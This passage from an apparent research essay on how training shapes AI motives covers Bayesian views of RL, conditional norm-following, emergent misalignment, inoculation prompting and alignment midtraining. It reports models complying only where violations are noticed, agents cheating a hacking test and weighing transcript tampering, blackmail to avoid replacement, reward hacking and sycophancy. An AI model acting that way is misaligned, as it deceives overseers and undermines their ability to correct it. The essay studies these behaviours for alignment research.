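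The starting odds determine how much of this evidence training needs. If they were 99:1, training would need four episodes to overcome them. The strength of the evidence from each episode also matters. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. When the cheese is a square or two from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner loses very little reward, so the episode might favour the intended rule by only 1.1:1. At that rate, training would need 24 episodes to overcome odds of 9:1.

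Information in the training data can be too weak to affect what an agent learns, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which protected it but earned nothing. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Training had rewarded apples and never shields, but an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

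The calculation resembles a known result about one kind of reinforcement learning, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best policy under such a penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here π₀ is the model before this stage of training, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The odds between two responses are therefore their starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. A factor of 4 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that this optimum is the Bayesian posterior with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

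But the formula describes responses, while the toy calculation applies similar arithmetic to rules. A network can contain both rules at once, and training usually stops before it reaches any optimum. An agent that always runs past the coin would also learn nothing from a level with the coin in a side passage, because it would never earn the reward there. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when the comparison with inference is literal, and studies the special case where the update is exactly a Bayesian update within one fixed probabilistic model. Language model training is not guaranteed to be such a case.

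### Where the prior tendencies come from

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also compares training to Bayesian updating and lists several factors that could act as a prior over motivations. Networks may favour motivations that take fewer parameters to represent or need less reasoning before each action. The intended motivation could have an advantage if pretraining and the developers' written specifications made it salient to the model. These factors often conflict, and nobody knows how to convert them into a ratio like 9:1.

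Small experiments show that such tendencies are hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents on coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The learning algorithm can also matter. *CoinRun* describes an algorithm that kept learning in the test levels without receiving any reward there. Its agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

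Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some were trained on one goal, and others on two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. The agents had coherent preferences, though the reward had not required them and the agents had never had to choose between objects in training. The researchers could give each object a single score for a given agent, and in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often.

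The order of training also affected the preferences. After learning a second goal, the agent still placed some value on features of the first. If it learned to seek red crosses and then red rings, its preference for red grew stronger, and it came to value rings much less than it would have if the two goals had not shared a colour. The existing preference for red already earned the reward, so there was little pressure to form a new one. In the toy calculation, the preferences learned in each stage of training act as the prior for the next.

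Reward in the last stage of training does not determine which of several equally rewarded rules an agent learns, but the whole history of reinforcement may still predict it well. Brown and Young built a simple model of how training changes the value an agent places on each feature, with a total of 57 adjustable parameters for all the agents. They fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real effect but explained a fairly small part of the variation. The agents were tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers trained each one only once.

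### Norms as prices

In CoinRun, the trainers could remove the ambiguity by moving the coin. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that trainers have no such remedy when a model could learn either to comply with a norm always or to comply only where somebody would notice a violation. Separating these policies would require records of what the model does when nothing records it, and such records cannot exist.

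Their argument starts from how norms reach a model. They define alignment training as training that shapes behaviour by rewarding or penalising it, and only scored episodes contribute to this training.

The next premise is that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains. Consider an email agent that negotiates a deal for its employer and must never disclose the private content of the messages it handles. For someone who holds this norm, closing the deal is no reason to disclose a message. Another norm can still override it, so forwarding a message that reveals a threat to somebody's safety may be right, but the value of the deal is irrelevant to that decision. A score cannot represent this difference, because it combines the points gained for closing the deal and the points lost for a disclosure into one total. Baum and colleagues infer that a policy that treats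 a norm as such a penalty will violate it whenever the gain is large enough, even if the violation is certain to be discovered.

They then add that training charges the price only where the grader notices a violation. A reviewer reads some transcripts and not others, and a reward model catches some kinds of disclosure and misses others. This gives three kinds of episode for the email agent:

| Episode | A policy that always complies | A policy that complies only where a violation would be noticed | What training registers |
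|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticed**: the grader would catch a disclosure | Forwards nothing | Forwards nothing | No difference |
| **Missed**: the episode has a score, but the grader would overlook a disclosure | Forwards nothing, and the deal stays stalled | Forwards a private message and closes the deal | More reward for the conditional policy |
| **Unscored**: nothing feeds back into training | Forwards nothing | Forwards a message when it pays | Nothing |

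*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the argument, takes no position on which policy a training run would produce. A bias towards simplicity favours unconditional compliance, because that policy doesn't require detecting observation, but a bias towards reusing existing abilities favours the conditional policy, because pretrained models can already distinguish tests from real use better than chance.

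The later paper breaks the tie by adding the premise that training also rewards finishing tasks. In some scored episodes, the task can be finished only through a violation that goes unnoticed. Baum and colleagues call the strength of the reward for finishing "goal pressure." Only the conditional policy earns this reward in those episodes, so training makes that policy more likely.

The rules disagree in these episodes, as they do when the coin is moved, but here the episodes favour the wrong rule. If the starting odds were 9:1 for unconditional compliance and each missed episode favoured the conditional policy by 4:1, two missed episodes would shift the odds to 16:9 for the conditional policy. This assumes that the conditional policy correctly judges when a violation would be noticed. If it wrongly expects a violation to go unnoticed, it discloses a message and is penalised, and that episode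 favours unconditional compliance. Which policy the overall effect favours therefore depends on how well the model can predict detection, and the size of the effect depends on how often a task can be finished only by an unnoticed violation. Baum and colleagues accept both points.

Baum and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. By one estimate, 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. Many agents expected the scoring program to check their transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in tampering with the transcripts. Apparently nobody had implemented the check. The agents' behaviour therefore depended on what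 they believed about detection, which fits the argument. But about 95% of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent", and Baum and colleagues say the case illustrates the mechanism but not how common it is. The case also does not show that rewards for unnoticed violations in training produced the disposition.

The remaining premises concern what developers should do. Deployed agents are mostly not scored on what they do, can often tell whether a violation would be discovered, and may have more to gain from one than they ever did in training. For some norms, such as keeping confidences, no benefit to the task should justify a violation. Relying on a model to keep these norms requires evidence of how it acts when nobody would notice a violation, and Baum and colleagues hold that nothing currently provides this evidence. They conclude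 that developers should make the violation impossible. For instance, the email agent could handle ordinary correspondence, while software outside its control holds any message to an unauthorised recipient until a person approves it.

### Whether trained networks weigh costs

The weakest step in the argument is the price premise, which infers the form of a policy from the form of the reward. A penalty only makes some outputs less likely. The email agent might forward fewer messages because it now estimates how bad a disclosure would be and compares that with the value of the deal. It might also stop treating a private message as something to forward. *The behavioral selection model* allows for constraints and habits like this, which depend on a property of the action rather than its consequences. In the noticed episodes, such a constraint earns exactly as much reward as a careful calculation,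 so by the underdetermination argument itself, we cannot infer from the reward that the model learned to calculate.

Baum and colleagues reply that their claim is about what the training objective encodes and selects for, not what the network contains. They accept that something like a constraint might emerge, but say that nothing in the objective selects for it and that no behavioural evidence could reveal it. If a network may contain constraints, however, it no longer follows that a large enough gain will outweigh every norm the agent learned from reward. To conclude that, they must also assume that a trained agent chooses by weighing gains against losses, yet they themselves say that an agent can pursue its ends while treating norms as constraints.

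In simulated companies where blackmail or a leak was the only way for a model to avoid replacement or reach its goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The models wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical and did it anyway. We would expect this if a model weighs a norm against what it would gain by breaking it, and the gain is large enough. But a model might also behave this way if training had never connected the norm with situations like this one. Varying the stakes while keeping everything else the same would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model is weighing the norm against the gain, violations should become more common as the gain grows.

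The claim about noticed and unnoticed violations does not depend on any of this. A habit of not forwarding messages could also apply only in situations that resemble supervised ones, and the scores would not show this.

### Whether text provides a second route

Developers may also give a model a written specification of norms to consult as it works, and editing the specification can change the model's behaviour without further training. Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the premise that norms reach a model only through reward, and that the objection "mistakes an input for a channel". How the model responds to the specification is part of its policy, which scored behaviour also shaped. A model that treats the specification as authoritative and one that follows it only where doing so is rewarded will behave alike wherever the grader would notice a deviation.

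But pretraining also shapes how a model responds to text, because it has already taught the model concepts such as honesty before reward is applied. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model* similarly objected that existing methods shape motivations more through natural text than through reward. The essay's author called this "partially true", but noted that much alignment training does use reinforcement learning.

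Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that the claim that training instils norms as prices does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, whether on demonstrations or on documents that explain norms, because such training does not penalise violations. They maintain that the indistinguishability claim still applies, because these data are "equally silent on unnoticed conduct".

That last claim seems too strong. Reward requires an episode that somebody or something scored, but a story can describe an assistant that keeps information confidential even when nobody will ever find out whether it did, and a document can explain why it should. Text can therefore cover the row of the table that reward cannot. Whether a model that learns to predict such a story will act like the assistant in it is a separate question, which researchers have begun to study by supplying different reasons for the same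 behaviour in training. Baum and colleagues mention that later Claude models reportedly score zero on the blackmail test after training on documents about Claude's constitution and fiction about ethical AI, but they reply that this is evidence only about situations in which somebody would notice a violation.

Documents of this kind would change the starting odds in the toy calculation. Later reinforcement learning that includes missed episodes could still shift the odds back. Early goals persisted in Brown and Young's agents, which gives some reason to think that values from an earlier stage can survive a later one, though a preference for red crosses is very different from a norm of confidentiality.

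### Whether tests or internals can break the tie

Developers can build episodes that look unsupervised but record everything. Baum and colleagues think that if a model discloses a message in such a test, it has shown that its compliance is conditional, but that compliance is uninformative because the model may have recognised the test. If developers train on these episodes, the model can learn whatever features still separate them from real unsupervised work.

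They go further and say that behavioural data give "no estimate at all" of what a model does where nobody would notice. This is true only if one assumes nothing about the model's ability to recognise tests. Suppose a conditional model fails to recognise one test in five, independently each time, and always discloses a message when this happens. It would pass 20 tests in a row only about 1% of the time, so a perfect record would be strong evidence against that hypothesis. But the one-in-five rate is hard to establish, and as models get better at recognising tests, the rate falls and a perfect record provides weaker evidence.

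Two policies can also behave alike but work differently inside, so examining the network could in principle tell them apart. This is easiest when the policy is simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree to steer an agent past lava to a goal. The researchers could tell from reading the tree alone that the agent had learned to solve that one layout, not to seek the goal. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck.

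Researchers cannot read such a list of rules from a large neural network, so they often train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as "the model thinks this is a test" from the network's internal activity. Baum and colleagues point out that if the labels for the probe come from observed behaviour, the probe inherits the original problem. Researchers can avoid this by checking the probe on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to comply only under certain conditions. But the probe may not work on a model that learned conditional compliance through ordinary training, especially if that training favoured violations that were hard to detect. Penalising a model whenever the probe fires would make the probe one more detector for it to evade, so developers who want to use the probe as evidence have reason to keep it out of training.

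## Experiments that reinforce the same behaviour under different reasons

When the training data fit two reasons equally well, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same behaviour, give each copy a different reason for it, and then test both in situations where the reasons call for different behaviour. Since the copies learned from identical examples, a consistent difference between them must come from what the researchers told them about the behaviour. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to leave the coin beside the right-hand wall in every level and try to change how likely the agent is, before training starts, to learn to seek the coin rather than the wall.

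Experimenters can give the model a reason through documents it trains on beforehand, or through the prompts that accompany the behaviour in training. For example, the user in a prompt might say she needs faulty code for a security class. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which makes it easy to keep the behaviour the same. But the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where two copies of a model with different dispositions write different replies and so receive different updates.

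### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) write a specification of how a model should behave and why. They train the model on synthetic documents that discuss the specification, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called midtraining. They then fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the demonstrations show an assistant expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like cheap and accessible things, are fond of American culture, or simply like cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on pro-American values. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first specification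 and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both on the same cheese demonstrations.

The two models then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The one with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

To check whether the documents alone could account for these values, Li and colleagues trained further models on the documents and general instructions but left out the cheese chats. These models showed the values less strongly, so the same chats had strengthened a liking for affordable things in one model and for American things in the other. Similarly, Brown and Young's maze agents already preferred red, and that preference grew stronger when red rings earned a reward.

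Nothing in the cheese tests pulled against the values, though. It costs a language model nothing to prefer the cheaper vase.

### Accepting replacement

Li and colleagues' second test, the agentic misalignment evaluation from Lynch and colleagues (2025), does give the model something to lose by behaving well. The model works as a company's email agent. It learns from the messages it handles that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash occurred in simulations of this kind.

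For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals from change. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model that knows only part of the situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage equanimity about being replaced. The demonstrations that followed were short conversations with a single reply. The test involves long sequences of tool use, and nobody tells the model that it faces an ethical choice, so the situation is well outside what the demonstrations covered.

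The main comparison is with a model that saw demonstrations containing written reasoning but no documents. This follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about its specification before it answers. The rates of harmful action, averaged over the tests, were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
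| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents improved Qwen2.5 enormously and Qwen3 less, since Qwen3 had already improved a lot from the demonstrations. Training on documents alone did much worse than training on both. With both models, documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning still beat demonstrations with reasoning but no documents, so the argument did not have to accompany every example of the behaviour.

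Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. The documents helped at every size. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given level of performance, and Qwen3 needed 10 to 60 times fewer, depending on whether the demonstrations included reasoning. With 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3 did nearly as well without the documents as with them. Both versions scored close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

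Unlike the cheese experiment, this one compares giving a reason with giving none. The documents were also about the same subject as the test, so a model that had read millions of words about AI systems and their own replacement might take replacement calmly even if the arguments about impermanence had no effect on it. Comparing documents that prescribe the same conduct with and without those arguments would test whether the arguments contribute anything.

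### Rules with and without explanations

Li and colleagues came close to this with three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values and motivations behind each rule, and the third broke each rule down into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three were used to generate the same amount of training data, so any advantage of the explanations over the subrules could not come from longer text or more data.

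Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. They differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets one of its own safety rules to justify doing harm. For instance, an agent might cite a rule about protecting company data as a reason to lock out the employee who plans to replace the agent. Policy misuse appeared in 20% of Qwen2.5's reasoning after training on the bare rules, in 12% after training on subrules and in 2% after training on explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

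This supports the idea that a model applies a rule better when the rule's purpose is explained. It is weaker evidence that the model has come to value that purpose. Like a subrule, an explanation helps show which cases the rule covers, and this would help even a model whose only goal was to comply. The figures also describe the models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why they acted.

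### Insecure code for a class

Putting the reason in the prompt takes less work than supplying it through a set of documents. The best-known case is a control in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant writes code with security flaws that the user did not request, and gives no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Emergent misalignment refers to this spread from a narrow fault to much worse behaviour elsewhere.

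In the control, the assistant's responses were the same, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained this way. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original paper's hypothesis that the assistant's conduct in the control can be explained without assuming malice. A programmer who writes a vulnerable example for students is just doing as asked, but one who slips a vulnerability into a customer's website is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

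If that is right, fine-tuning teaches the model both the response and something about what sort of assistant would write it. This would also explain the cheese result. In both cases, several characters could produce the trained behaviour, and the context makes one of them more likely.

Later work has found less consistent results for both halves of the finding. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. But of 12 open models from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, only 2 became misaligned in both training runs. The teaching control has also shown some misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that Dickson (2025) found more misalignment in the control than in the untouched model, though still less than in the model trained on unrequested insecure code. In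 its own experiments, the 2026 paper could not distinguish the control from the main condition by their judged rates. A stated purpose seems to reduce the spread of bad behaviour in some models, but the size of the reduction varies considerably.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups independently turned this effect into a training method at about the same time, and later agreed on a name for it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, start with data that teach something useful together with something unwanted. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted part to each training prompt, leave the responses unchanged, and remove the instruction after training.

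Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. GPT-4.1 trained on these answers normally shows both habits in unrelated conversations. If every training prompt begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English, often still in capitals. If the instruction is about capitals instead, the model later answers in Spanish in lower case.

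A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the response in the data. Consider only the choice between Spanish and English, and let p be the probability the model gives to Spanish and z the log-odds of Spanish, the quantity that training pushes up. Then:

d(log p)/dz = 1 − p

Under an ordinary prompt, the model might give Spanish a probability of 0.02, so the push towards Spanish is 0.98. With the instruction, the probability might be 0.95, so the push is only 0.05, about 20 times weaker. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so training pushes towards them as strongly as before. Tan and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which an instruction that makes a trait less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

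They then applied the method to emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code, while the models still learned each dataset's narrow habit. One of the datasets contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Evidently a model can infer something bad about the assistant from responses that most people would find harmless.

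The content of the instruction matters. With the insecure code, an instruction that mentioned the assistant's subtle coding errors worked, but a very similar one that did not mention them failed. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The same approach with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

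Wichers and colleagues tested the method against flaws that graders commonly let through. They trained a Qwen model entirely on code that passes a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer, using prompts that asked for such code. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. They also trained a Gemma model on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the assistant always agreed. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. This effect could be surprisingly sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

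Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. This fits the calculation. A fifth case fits less well, because none of the instructions made the Qwen model cheat on the coding tasks before training, yet they still reduced how much it learned to cheat. They may have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in samples, or the simple account may leave something out.

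Both groups used only supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning at Anthropic, telling the model during training that reward hacking on its coding tasks was allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this substantially reduced the misalignment that otherwise spread from reward hacking to other behaviour. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* also presented reward hacking as acceptable, but they did not have this effect on a Llama model. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that prompts work better than documents, but a prompt has the advantage of being in the model's context when it cheats.

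If an instruction makes cheating acceptable during training, the model may keep cheating whenever that instruction is present. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models with a sentence about passing the test added to each prompt. The models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time in training, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and had not become deeply internalised.

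### When the excuse becomes a trigger

If the model in the teaching control wrote insecure code because a teacher needed it, that reason should apply to requests for vulnerable examples and to little else. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on the same data and then asking it ordinary questions in the style of the training prompts. They presented each question as class material, with a note that it was for legitimate purposes only.

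With this framing, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average over seven training runs, compared with almost never without it. The rate was much higher on some questions. When asked about gender roles, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the framing. The effect in GPT-4o was tiny, at 0.3%.

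A teacher's need for vulnerable code gives a model no reason to insult women, so these models must have learned more than the supplied reason. They also seem to have learned that the assistant behaves badly in conversations that look a certain way.

Inoculation prompting had similar lingering effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction about being malicious and evil. The models later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to 1% or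 less in most runs. Restoring that instruction during testing raised the rate to nearly 100%, and the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates in some models.

This last result is hard to explain if the models treat the instruction as a reason for their behaviour. A person who plays an odd character on request will stop when asked not to. These models responded to the resemblance between the two sentences, even though the second asks for the opposite. However, a differently worded inoculation worked better, and the persona came back only under prompts very close to the original.

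Conditional behaviour of this kind can also arise when nobody supplies a reason. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. The code itself had marked the context in which the assistant behaved badly. Some of a teaching prompt's effect may likewise come from its being a recognisable label. Labelling can't explain all of the effect, since irrelevant instructions of a fixed form failed to inoculate in Tan and colleagues' experiments. But the possibility that it explains some makes a low rate of misalignment on standard questions a poor test of which reason a model has learned.

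Training that more closely resembles Anthropic's use seems to reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that told it to do so. When another model had written the wrong answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if the instruction was present. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, as a model does in reinforcement learning, this fell to 11.6%, and related prompts no longer triggered misalignment. Training on self-written answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Including reasoning in the training data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

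### Documents about aligned and misaligned AIs

The cheese models kept the values from their documents through a modest amount of fine-tuning, but a commercial model goes through far more training after that point. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, examined what survives further training. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained the first on about 340 million tokens of stories, articles and lectures in which an AI chooses an aligned action, with an account of why it avoided the alternative. They trained the second on matching documents in which the AI chooses the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had supervised and reinforcement training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

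The versions ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues (2026) had found with the same documents. The order mostly disappeared in tests less similar to the documents. The aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on most of the chat tests, which covered deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's specification. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the version trained on misaligned documents did better. The three versions did not differ significantly on average in agentic tests of scheming and of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

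With either set of documents, the model behaved at least as well in chat as it did with none. OpenAI suggests that both sets made AI alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, the topic of the documents mattered more than that AI's behaviour or its reasons for it.

This seems to contradict the results for model spec midtraining, but the two studies did rather different things:

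| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | Discuss a specification and the reasons for it | Describe AIs choosing aligned or misaligned actions |
| **Amount** | 41 million tokens in the scaling test | About 340 million tokens |
| **Later training** | Conversations that demonstrate the specification | Mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks |
| **Tests** | Harmful acts to avoid replacement | A wide range of chat and agentic tests |

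The amount of text cannot explain the difference, since the study with more text found the smaller effect. The later training is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues found that documents worked well only when combined with demonstrations of the behaviour they explained. OpenAI's model received no such demonstrations and was not later trained in the behaviour its documents explained.

The subject of the tests probably matters too. Li and colleagues' specification and evaluation were both about self-preservation. OpenAI's aligned documents clearly beat the misaligned ones on only one chat test, a blackmail scenario in which the model faces replacement. The order of training also differed. The Qwen models had learned to be assistants before they saw the documents, whereas OpenAI's models saw the documents before any reasoning training, which could then have overwritten the documents'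 effect.

### The same documents with different later training

The two studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest which difference mattered. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) kept the documents fixed and varied what came afterwards. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who always minimise cost, and others on documents about clerks who follow a charter. The charter excludes crews without the necessary skill, otherwise favours those who have had the least work, and never mentions price. Because the world is fictional, the models had no prior bias for or against its rules, though they may well have had one about saving money.

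All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. In new cases where the charter required a different crew from the cheapest one, a 110-billion-parameter model with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one with the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result with a larger model and a more discriminating test.

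The researchers next replaced 164 of the assignments, 2% of the total, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time, even though the documents had amounted to 190 million tokens. The toy calculation about CoinRun gives a reason to expect this. The 8,028 ambiguous cases don't change the odds, and if each of the others shifts them by 4:1, ten are enough to overturn odds of a million to one. Real graders make mistakes, so a training set in which 98% of cases fit the intended reason and 2% favour another one seems plausible.

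Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. Baum and colleagues had argued that training by reward can teach a norm only as something to weigh against other gains. After purely ambiguous training, the charter model chose the charter's crew about equally often however large the extra cost, as if the charter were more like a constraint than something to weigh against cost. After training with the 2% of conflicting cases, it chose that crew much less often as the extra cost rose. This shows that a few examples can turn something that behaves like a constraint into something that behaves like a trade-off. It does not refute Baum and colleagues, because their premise concerns reward and this training used demonstrations.

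In a further experiment, the researchers replaced supervised demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. Under supervised training, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34% over a control without them. Under reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was 8%, and models with different documents all ended up choosing the cheaper crew slightly more than half the time. A plausible explanation is that finding the lowest price takes a single comparison while applying the charter takes several steps, so choosing by price is an easier way to earn the reward for a model that cannot write out its reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, the documents made a moderate difference before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it.

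The type of later training therefore probably explains part of the disagreement between OpenAI and Li and colleagues. It is not decisive, since Kutasov and colleagues report that some effects of Anthropic's documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in one main setting, and they expect frontier developers to have better methods than the public ones their study copied.

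### Whether the model acts on the reason it was given

If the documents work, and a model that learned to prefer cream cheese for its affordability also prefers buses to taxis, it may be choosing whichever option it believes costs less. But the documents may have taught it to associate a certain kind of assistant with a certain kind of object, so it picks cream cheese and buses because they seem like what that assistant would pick. It would then keep picking them even if their prices doubled. Or it may have acquired a taste for plain things, which are usually cheap. Any of these would produce the preferences Li and colleagues measured.

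In the charter experiment, the documents described all seven clauses of the charter, but Baines and colleagues trained some models on demonstrations that relied on only five. A model that followed the five because they belonged to the charter should also follow the other two. The 110-billion-parameter model did so 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two clauses in the documents with descriptions of clerks who followed them. So these models probably learned some of the clauses one at a time, from examples, and had only a weak tendency to follow the charter as a whole.

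In an invented version of Python, training models on half of the rules made them less likely to follow the other half, though the documents had covered all of them. Forgetting could explain some of this, since even a model disposed to follow every rule has to remember the rules. The researchers could not tell whether their models failed to recall the charter or ignored it. In some of the reasoning they collected, the model quotes the charter word for word and then picks the cheapest crew anyway. The charter model that had seen the conflicting cases still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the one that had not.

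A more direct test would change a fact that the supposed reason depends on. Researchers could convince the affordability model that a dairy glut has made Brie cheaper than cream cheese, without saying which it should prefer. If the model cares about affordability, it should switch to Brie.

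## Tracing a behaviour back to its training data and rewards

The researchers who taught models to prefer cream cheese chose the training data themselves, so they only had to observe how it changed the models' behaviour. Developers who notice an unexpected habit in a finished model have to work backwards from the behaviour, searching datasets, rewards and earlier versions of the model for whatever produced it.

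### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search of this kind. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little concern until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

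Mentions of goblins were most common in responses to users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

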